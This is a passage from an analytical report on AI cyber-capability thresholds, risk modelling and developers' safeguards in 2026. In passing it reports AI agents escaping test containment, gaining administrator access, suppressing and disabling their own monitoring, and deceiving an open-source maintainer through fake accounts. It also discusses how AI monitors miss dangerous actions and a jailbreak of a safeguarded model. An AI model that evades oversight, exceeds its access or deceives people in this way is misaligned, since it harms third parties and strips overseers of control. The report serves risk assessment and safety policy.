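OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if, with no help from a person, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity across many well-protected systems that matter in the real world. A model also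 counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. Astra was still in development when OpenAI made its August announcement.

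Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single critical level for cyber capabilities. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. To estimate this uplift, Google DeepMind looks at how much AI could cut the cost of past attacks. It also sets an alert threshold, at which a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

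The Forum's list also gave a cyber threshold for Anthropic: the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic rewrote its policy eleven days after the list came out. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none specifically for cyber attacks. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

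The blog rud.is (2026) pointed out that cyber had no chapter or rating in Anthropic's August risk report, yet accounted for more of the report's changes than anything else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), called the exclusion odd, although he understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic does assess cyber offence under a separate framework, which it wrote to comply with California law and described in December 2025. That framework sorts models' capabilities into tiers. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed legal obligations for developers that cover four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations.

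| Threshold | What the model must do | Against what target | With how much human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, non-expert condition | Significantly help people with limited expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks | Not specified | A person carries out the attack |
| Frontier Model Forum, autonomy condition | Carry out an attack from start to finish | Not specified | None |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or any software with practically important flaws | Little or none for the automated part |
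| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit zero-days of all severity levels, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | None for the exploits; a general goal for the attack |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Add expected harm at severe scale | Not specified | Any amount |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | No cyber threshold | – | – |

### One set of facts, several answers

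In May, outsiders knew roughly the following about Mythos Preview. Without help, it could find unknown flaws in several well-protected programs and write working exploits for them. It had also completed attacks on undefended simulated networks. As far as they knew, nobody had tested it against an organization with security staff or measured how much it helped a novice.

The table applies the definitions to these facts, along with three others from the Frontier Model Forum's list.

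| Definition | Met? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes | Automated discovery and exploitation is enough |
| OpenAI, Critical | Unclear | Several programs may not be "many" critical systems, and an undefended network is not a hardened target |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | The facts include no estimate of harm |
| Anthropic, current policy | Does not apply | The policy has no cyber threshold |
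| Anthropic, as listed in February | Probably | New zero-day exploit chains were one of its examples |
| Forum, non-expert condition | Unclear | Nobody has tested non-experts |
| Forum, autonomy condition | Arguably | It sets no standard for defences, but the simulated attacks began inside the network |
| Amazon | Probably | A moderately skilled person could use the model to find and exploit valuable new flaws |
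| Microsoft, Critical | Probably | Helping a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws is enough |
| Meta, automated compromise | No evidence | The target must be a company network that follows best practice |

Two people could agree on every fact about this model and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, because Microsoft and Meta define the threshold differently. The model would probably meet Microsoft's definition, but someone using Meta's would ask for another test.

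More testing would settle only some of these rows. AISI's Zero Energy range had many good protections but no staff watching it, so it counts as a hardened target only if "hardened" describes the machines alone. The Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on what security "best practice" means.

Another problem with definitions based on uplift is that whether a model crosses the threshold can change while the model stays the same. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today gives them nothing, because ordinary scanners find it too. Anthropic used the example in a draft method for judging how serious a jailbreak is, but it applies equally well to thresholds.

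Amazon counts only help beyond what other publicly available tools provide, while Google compares a model with a world without generative AI. Once a good open-weight model is available, an equally capable new model could therefore meet Google's definition but not Amazon's. In April, people also disagreed about how much new models added to what was already possible. Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers could not say how much the new models raised the danger, because much of what Mythos Preview did might already have been possible.

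### Declaring too early and too late

A developer that declares too early that a threshold has been crossed may withhold a useful model from hospitals and software maintainers, and people may take its next warning less seriously. If it declares this too late, attackers may get the model before anyone has prepared.

Let *E* be the cost of declaring too early, *L* the cost of declaring too late, and *p* the probability that the model has really crossed the threshold. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pL*. Declaring is the better choice when

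*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*)

If declaring the threshold crossed too late does nine times as much harm as declaring it too early, the developer should declare once the probability that it has been crossed reaches 10%. If the two errors do equal harm, it should wait for 50%. Someone who thinks restrictions mostly hurt defenders will see more harm in declaring too early, and so will reasonably ask for stronger evidence, even if they agree about what the model can do.

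In August, OpenAI used a low-probability standard of this kind, "cannot rule out." Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a similar one, which let the company keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

Suppose a developer declares that a threshold has been crossed whenever there is at least a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A failed test rarely lowers the probability enough to avoid a declaration under such a standard. For example, testers might start with a probability of 30% and think that a model with the ability would still fail their test 40% of the time. If a model without the ability always fails, then a failure lowers the probability to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.70), or about 15%, and the developer would still have to declare the threshold crossed.

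A capable model might fail a test for several reasons. Testers often give models less computing time or simpler supporting software than a determined attacker would, as AISI does to keep its results comparable. Google DeepMind accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them. The tested version may also be weaker than the one people eventually use, as it was when AISI first tested Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version only if it judges the gains large enough to matter.

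A test can also become too easy to show that a model is below the next threshold, as AISI's puzzles did. This is happening outside cybersecurity too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic, writing about an unreleased model, said the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The rud.is commentary links this problem to automated research.

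Other weaknesses, such as memorized solutions and undefended ranges, can lead developers to declare a threshold crossed too early. Anthropic stopped relying on preset tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It now prefers a reasoned argument about each model, but concedes that developers may differ widely on what makes a good argument. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination would be enough.

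### Trials with novices

The most direct test of uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers would randomly assign people with no security training to work either with the model or with a search engine and existing tools, then count how many in each group completed an attack on a simulated company. AISI or a university could run the trial if the developer supplied a version of the model that did not refuse to help with attacks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview already lists two uplift trials in biology, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario.

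If 5% of people succeeded without the model and 30% with it, sceptics who think exploits add little would have good reason to change their minds. About 35 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 435 in each group. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence against modest uplift, which could still matter if thousands of novices tried. A large trial that found no difference would be good reason to doubt that access to a model replaces expertise.

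The comparison group could distort a trial's result. The trial measures what the new model adds if that group can use an older open-weight model, but what AI adds in general if the group has no AI. Researchers could separate the two effects by using three groups, with the new model, an older one and no AI. Recruiting people who resemble criminals is harder, because volunteers face no risk of arrest and may give up sooner.

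A trial with novices would also leave out the groups that could do the most damage. The Forum notes that most frameworks contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, so researchers should repeat the trial with professionals.

### Networks with people defending them

The biggest gap in the capability evidence is probably whether a model can beat a network defended by security staff. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. A large company could go further by letting a model attack an isolated copy of its network while its usual security team responded.

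Suppose a model broke into a network from outside and reached its goal in 10 of 20 attempts, against a security team of normal size that did not know when to expect it. That would come close to meeting Meta's definition, and it would answer the objection that models have only beaten networks that nobody was defending. It would take more attempts for failure to be reassuring, because testers would need 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the model's true success rate was below 10%.

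Defenders who know a test is under way will watch more closely than usual. A copied network also has few real users, so an intruder's activity stands out more than it would on a real one. Both effects make the attack look harder than it is. Testers could partly correct for this by having skilled human attackers try the same network under the same conditions. If the humans fail too, the model's failure is less informative.

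### Zero-days and the time from fix to exploit

The best evidence on whether defenders gain most from wide access would come from comparing how many flaws attackers exploit with how many defenders find and fix. Google already counts exploited zero-days, and software maintainers have records of the flaws that defenders reported and fixed. If exploited zero-days rose faster than defenders' finds for a year or more, while defenders had access to equally good models, supporters of wide access should become less confident. Those who want tighter restrictions should reconsider if exploited zero-days fell both in number and relative to defenders' finds.

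The ratio can mislead on its own. If attackers exploit 10 zero-days in a year when defenders find 1,000 flaws, then 20 in a year when defenders find 4,000, the ratio halves from 1% to 0.5% even though attackers have used twice as many zero-days. Researchers should report both numbers and count only serious flaws in a fixed set of products. Even then, investigators may not discover an attack until months after it happens, so the most recent counts of exploited zero-days will be too low.

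The median time from fix to exploit has a similar problem, because it covers only the flaws that attackers exploited. A better measure is the share of all serious, newly fixed flaws that attackers exploit within seven days. National agencies and security companies can collect the data with honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attempts to break in.

That share matters most relative to how quickly organizations install fixes. If it rose from 1% to 10% while most organizations still took two weeks to patch, exploitation would have become a more immediate danger. If they patched within two days, the same rise could do much less harm. Researchers would have to check that the recorded exploits work, because AI also produces many that do not. They would also have to exclude flaws that attackers were using before the fix came out.

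### Losses and new attackers

Losses are closest to what people care about, but they are the hardest evidence to connect to a particular model. Insurers, financial regulators and governments that require companies to report attacks could collect the data. If losses stayed well above the earlier trend for two years among organizations whose defences had not weakened, that would be strong evidence that AI capability had begun to lead to harm. To find out how much of the rise AI caused, investigators would need to check a random sample of incidents for signs of AI use, instead of relying on the cases companies choose to publicize.

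One huge theft can account for most of a year's total losses, and the value of cryptocurrency losses changes with the currency's price. New reporting laws can also make losses appear to rise when they haven't. Publishing the number of losses above a fixed size alongside the total would help.

Flat losses are evidence against a steady AI-driven rise in ordinary crime, but much weaker evidence against a risk of rare disasters. If the chance of a disaster were 10% each year, the chance of three years in a row without one would still be about 73%. This makes Google's threshold especially hard to test against experience, because expected harm can be high before any harm occurs.

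Evidence about who is attacking could arrive sooner. The most persuasive case would be a group with a long record of simple fraud suddenly carrying out the kind of attack only specialists had managed before, with logs showing that a model did the difficult part. Several such cases from different investigators would support the claim that access to a model replaces expertise. Developers have some of the logs, incident responders see the victims' machines, and police can learn about attackers' backgrounds after an arrest.

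Investigators would have to rule out that the group had hired an expert or bought the exploit. They also can't infer skill from the attack as easily as they used to, because sophisticated malware no longer shows that an expert was involved if a model can write it for anyone. Among the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, technical skill was already a poor guide to risk.

Developers' records contain little evidence so far about the strongest models. Anthropic (2026) reported in September on the misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Effective safeguards could explain that, but so could restricted access or undetected misuse.

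## How this changes the argument about catastrophic risk

The evidence from 2026 supports the four premises of the earlier risk case to very different degrees.

| Earlier premise | Status in December 2026 | How it would read now |
|---|---|---|
| Future models may carry out serious attacks or make them much easier | Observed | Current models can carry out long attacks without help, at least where nobody is responding |
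| Attackers will get hold of these models | Observed for cheaper and open-weight models, better supported for the strongest | Attackers already run AI agents, and open models are at or near the level Mythos Preview had in April |
| Defences will not keep up | Better supported for the short run, a forecast for the long run | Many organizations repair software more slowly than models find flaws in it |
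| The harm will be severe | Still a forecast | Some AI-enabled attacks will do far more damage than any so far |

The earlier argument also assumed that a human attacker directs the model. The attacks that began in developers' own tests add the premise that a capable model may attack people nobody told it to attack. This has happened several times, so far with little harm.

Suppose that in 2024 someone gave the four premises probabilities of 50%, 80%, 60% and 10%, each assuming that the ones before it were true. That made the probability of severe harm by this route 2.4%. If the same person now raises the first three to 100%, 95% and 80% and leaves the fourth at 10%, the probability rises to 7.6%. With these invented numbers, someone can accept nearly all of this year's evidence, conclude that the danger has roughly tripled, and still think a severe outcome unlikely. More evidence about capability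 would hardly change this person's estimate, because the remaining doubt is mostly about how bad the attacks could get.

### Attempts, success and loss

A simple model of the harm from one type of attack multiplies three terms:

Expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

In the invented example below, AI triples the number of attempts and makes the success rate half as high again.

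| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100 million |
| With AI | 3,000 | 15% | $1 million | $450 million |
| With AI and faster patching | 3,000 | 7.5% | $1 million | $225 million |
| With AI, faster patching and better backups | 3,000 | 7.5% | $500,000 | $112.5 million |

Because the terms multiply, harm grows 4.5 times, more than either change would cause alone. Multiplication also helps defenders. Here, halving both the success rate and the loss cuts harm to a quarter, which cancels nearly all of the increase.

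*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, each for a different attack, such as phishing by amateurs or ransomware against a small company. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised expected harm above a baseline without AI. No single term accounted for most of the change across the nine models.

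The inputs were weak, however. Human experts assessed only one of the nine attacks, and a language model simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. On the attack that both assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues also left out how defenders might respond, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

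*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a model at the level of Mythos Preview. It starts from an estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. It calculates that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. That implies a public release would add roughly $67 billion a year in harm, or 13% of the baseline.

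Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs as illustrations, so the $67 billion is very rough. The baseline is also uncertain: GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* gives it a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, the same method would put the added harm at about $13 billion. But an extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central baseline estimate, far too little to detect in the yearly total.

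### Why an average hides rare disasters

A country that loses $1 million in each of 1,000 cyber thefts a year loses $1 billion in total. A country with no everyday cybercrime but a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion attack has the same expected annual loss. The second country has a 90% chance of going a decade without any losses, but a single attack could overwhelm its banks and emergency services.

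If AI raised the neighbour's yearly risk from 1% to 2%, the chance of such an attack within ten years would rise from about 10% to 18%. The country's loss statistics for those ten years would most likely still include no losses from one.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles extreme events badly. They asked experts for a best guess and a plausible range, and people find it hard to allow for extreme cases when giving such estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the extremes separately and telling decision-makers how likely harm is to exceed a given amount.

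*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that insurers need much more capital when the same expected loss comes from rare, large events. Sellers (2026) reported in October, in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, that cyber insurance prices were still falling despite warnings from JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The falling prices suggest that insurers don't expect a surge in ordinary claims. They are weaker evidence about disasters, because an insurer can cap what it pays and leave the victim with the rest of the loss.

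A more direct approach would be to price particular disasters in advance. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

### Whether a cyberattack can be a catastrophe

The answer depends partly on the yardstick. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law for developers of frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

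- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Cyberattacks have already passed the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. October's theft from Binance took $6 billion. The world economy absorbed these losses, so $1 billion is a low bar for a catastrophe.

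The condition about human oversight is much stricter. If a criminal had a model write malware as destructive as NotPetya and then released it, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, because a person directed the model. The earlier case for risk was mostly about such attacks. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the single-incident rule, their yearly totals cannot show whether a model meets the definition.

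Other thresholds for catastrophic harm vary widely. xAI's 2025 framework set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The 272 experts surveyed for that paper in late 2025 gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, on average, a more than 10% chance of causing harm on that scale within five years, even with practical safeguards. But this category also includes biological and autonomous weapons, so the survey gives no separate figure for cyberattacks. No known cyberattack has caused close to $100 billion in damage.

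### Routes to a larger attack

**Software used everywhere.** WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Both could have been worse, but an accidental kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

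Both worms relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacker group had leaked shortly before. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to such a worm is getting an exploit that takes control of widely used software without the user doing anything. Models have become much better at writing exploits, so here the bottleneck argument is a reason for more concern. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit let an attacker take full control of a machine over the internet, but far fewer people use FreeBSD than Windows, and the model failed at the equivalent attack on Linux.

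In a survey that began in 2025, Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit within three months. On that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents, so the result is only approximate.

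The median expert expected AI to give hackers that much help by 2031, and the median forecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. When they published in July, they did not believe any publicly available model gave that much help, but they could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would. Open models have since come close to Mythos Preview's capability, so someone needs to test whether the survey's assumption now holds.

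**Critical infrastructure.** GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is around 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest past cyberattack on a grid. The attacker would also have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. AI agents could do some of this work, since many copies can run at once, but the published tests involve one network at a time. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, but fear of retaliation gives them a strong reason not to. GovAI considers a grid attack that causes $10 billion in damage considerably easier.

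**Finance.** An attack on a large bank could cost far more than the money stolen if customers who could not see their balances rushed to withdraw their savings. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that the most extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017 and that attacks on banks and similar firms could endanger the whole financial system. In October, G7 finance ministers approved drills for AI attacks on banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). The drills show that governments take the scenario seriously, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is.

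**Many attacks at once.** *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts how Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government. A wave of moderate attacks can do this much damage because victims compete for the same recovery specialists. Suppose a country's specialists can restore ten hospitals a week. If attackers disable ten hospitals, the total disruption is 10 hospital-weeks. If they disable 100 at the same time, the last ten wait ten weeks and the total is 550 hospital-weeks, so ten times as many attacks cause 55 times as much disruption.

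Anterola and colleagues hold the loss per attack constant, so their model leaves out this effect. The effect could matter a lot for AI, which may add more attacks on poorly defended systems than on well-defended ones. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic’s Mythos moment* predicts roughly this pattern, in which attacking well-secured systems still requires experience.

A cyberattack could therefore plausibly meet California's standard for a catastrophe and, in the worst cases, the $100 billion standard. A long blackout or a wave of attacks on hospitals could also kill more than 50 people. Killing a million people through a computer network alone would be much harder, and the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to think it has become more likely.

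### From cyber misuse to biology

Mythos Preview's hacking ability seems to have come from general progress in coding and reasoning, and the same progress could bring dangerous skills in biology that no developer aimed for. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip adds that people could dismiss AI cyber risk for years because there was no evidence of real-world impact, and that this position sounded defensible until it abruptly stopped sounding that way.

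Most of the detailed evidence about cyber capabilities does not carry over to biological risk. A model can try an exploit, see it fail within seconds and try again thousands of times. Biological experiments can take days or weeks, and they require materials, equipment and practical skill. A high score on a cyber range is therefore very weak evidence of how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

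Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply their expected-harm formula to biology, but found too little evidence to support an estimate. Trials that compare people doing biological work with and without a model would be much more informative than further hacking tests.

Biological harm is also harder to undo than cyber harm, since a company can restore its files from a backup but nobody can reverse an outbreak. This is a good reason to act on weaker evidence in biology, even for someone who thinks this year's cyber results barely change the probability of a biological attack.

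### From test incidents to loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. OpenAI's agents arguably met California's condition about evading a developer's control when they escaped their test environment in July, although the harm was far below the law's thresholds.

Several steps of the loss-of-control argument that were once speculative have now been observed in these incidents. Containment failed, monitoring did not detect the failure, and models kept working on a task after they had good evidence that they were attacking outsiders. Hacking skill also bears directly on loss of control, because a model that is better at breaking into networks has more ways to get out of its developer's network.

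To support the rest of the argument, investigators would also have to show that a model pursued goals beyond its task, resisted attempts to shut it down, or could keep itself running on computers its developer did not control. It matters a great deal whether staff can end an escape once they notice it.

It would be more worrying if a model deceived its own developer to get around controls. SB 53 requires developers to report such deception if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer of an open-source project through fake accounts. That was serious misconduct, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic could lose control of the model than deceiving Anthropic would be.

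### From cyber skill to stolen models

A model's weights are files on a company's network, so hacking skill is more relevant to stealing them than to biology. OpenAI's models have taken control of the research section of AISI's simulated Zero Energy network, and in July the company's agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

Stealing a model's weights would strengthen the premise that attackers will get hold of capable models, because a thief could adapt the stolen copy and pass it on. Participants in panels summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) treated weight theft as a geopolitical risk for this reason. Each stolen model could also help its new owner steal the next one.

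But Zero Energy had no staff responding to the attack, while a leading AI company can have people watching its most valuable files. The weights of a large model are also large files, so copying them out creates network traffic that the company can look for. Even after a successful theft, running the model at scale takes many expensive chips. A developer could test the danger by putting dummy weights in a defended copy of its network and having an AI model try to steal them.

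The public might not learn quickly if a model's weights were stolen. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but they have to report a theft only if it results in death or injury.

### Cyber harm as an early warning

On a more hopeful reading of 2026, sudden catastrophe has become less likely because governments and developers saw what the models could do while the damage was still small. Cyberattacks come in all sizes, but small ones are much more common than huge ones, and most attacks leave evidence that helps defenders repair the weakness. Murray and colleagues call cybersecurity a potential early warning signal for AI risk.

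The history of worms supports this argument. Halstead and Righetti note that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years.

But WannaCry was about as clear a warning as a cyberattack can be, and NotPetya still did roughly ten times as much damage six weeks later, using some of the same leaked exploits. Microsoft had released the fix before either attack.

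A warning is therefore most useful when people respond quickly. Suppose a weakness carries a 10% yearly chance of disaster until someone corrects it. The chance of disaster before the correction is about 2.6% if it takes three months and 19% if it takes two years. Developers can change their own tests within months, as several did after the summer's incidents, but water utilities and volunteer maintainers often need much longer.

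Cyber incidents can serve as an early warning of biological attacks or loss of control only if they are evidence about those dangers. Sceptics who think that hacking results are no evidence about biological risk therefore cannot also expect them to give us time to prepare for a biological attack.

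## What is now expected of developers

Developers can act on a warning faster than a water utility can, because they decide how to run their own tests, who may use a model, and what happens to the flaws it finds. The law sets few rules for these decisions. Most of the changes since July are voluntary commitments that a company could withdraw, and the most demanding measures are still proposals.

### Whether to continue a training run

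OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model OpenAI never plans to release. Fortune (2026) quotes a stricter sentence, in which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Specifying a standard is easier than meeting it, so that promise alone might not stop development for long.

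On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold, but smaller runs continued, as did Astra work that already met the new security rules. This was only a partial halt, but OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was Critical.

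The new rules require stronger isolation, so that one compromised program cannot reach the internet by itself. OpenAI also changed how it monitors training:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which check what the model did with its tools and any reasoning they can read.
3. If the model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages staff.
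4. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, a substantial amount for a company racing its competitors. Before July, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

The system was tested in a real incident on 20 September, when an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work. If the alert had the highest priority, staff far exceeded their own 30-minute limit. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes'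 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for each stage of a model's development.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Tests of the model's behaviour, filters and monitoring |
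| Public release | Outside customers | Tests of the model's behaviour, filters and later investigation of suspicious users |

A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each new stage. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time for safety work.

Internal use may be the most difficult stage, because a misbehaving model could interfere with the systems meant to contain it. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

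OpenAI also built a central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and stops it if the switch itself fails, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The speed matters because OpenAI sometimes runs very large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that 日本時事新聞 reports it used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Together, 10,000 agents do about 97 hours of work in 35 seconds and 25,000 hours of work in 2.5 hours.

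A faster switch would have made little difference in September, because most of the delay came before anyone stopped the work. OpenAI now deals with part of this problem by automatically pausing a job if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff still have to decide about behaviour that is harder to classify.

Another weakness is that the monitors are mostly AI systems too. METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on prompts to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Two monitors that each miss 5% of dangerous actions will both miss one in 400 if their errors are independent, but could both miss as many as one in 20 if they tend to miss the same ones. Developers therefore need to test their monitors together as well as separately.

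The three views agree most about testing. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that capability has led to much harm yet, want more investment in AI control. Supporters of wide access lose little from better containment except for some delay before release. People who think models have crossed a threshold also want developers to show that a run is safe before continuing it.

OpenAI accepts part of this. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders can reject them, and a board committee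 oversees the decisions, so nobody outside OpenAI can stop a run.

### Who may use the model

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. About 150 organizations had received the preview by June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

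Anthropic offered these organizations up to $100 million in credits, enough for roughly 5,000 searches like the one that found the OpenBSD flaw. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Places are limited, so it is sensible that the programme concentrates on companies whose fixes protect many other people. But it leaves out most organizations that run software without writing much of it. A hospital, for example, benefits from Microsoft's fixes but cannot use the model to check its own booking system.

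Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold, so it does not seem to have required this restriction on cyber grounds. The company made one of the year's most important release decisions by judgement rather than by a published rule. That let it respond to a danger its policy did not list, but it left outsiders with no published standard for deciding when the restriction should end. Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, but it did not say in its announcement how reliable they had to be.

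Two months later, Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough to offer everyone a safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5, while keeping Claude Mythos 5 restricted (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). It did the same in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

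The division gives the public most of the model's general ability while blocking much of its hacking skill. But Fable still has that skill, so a jailbreak can restore access to it. A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls in June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases".

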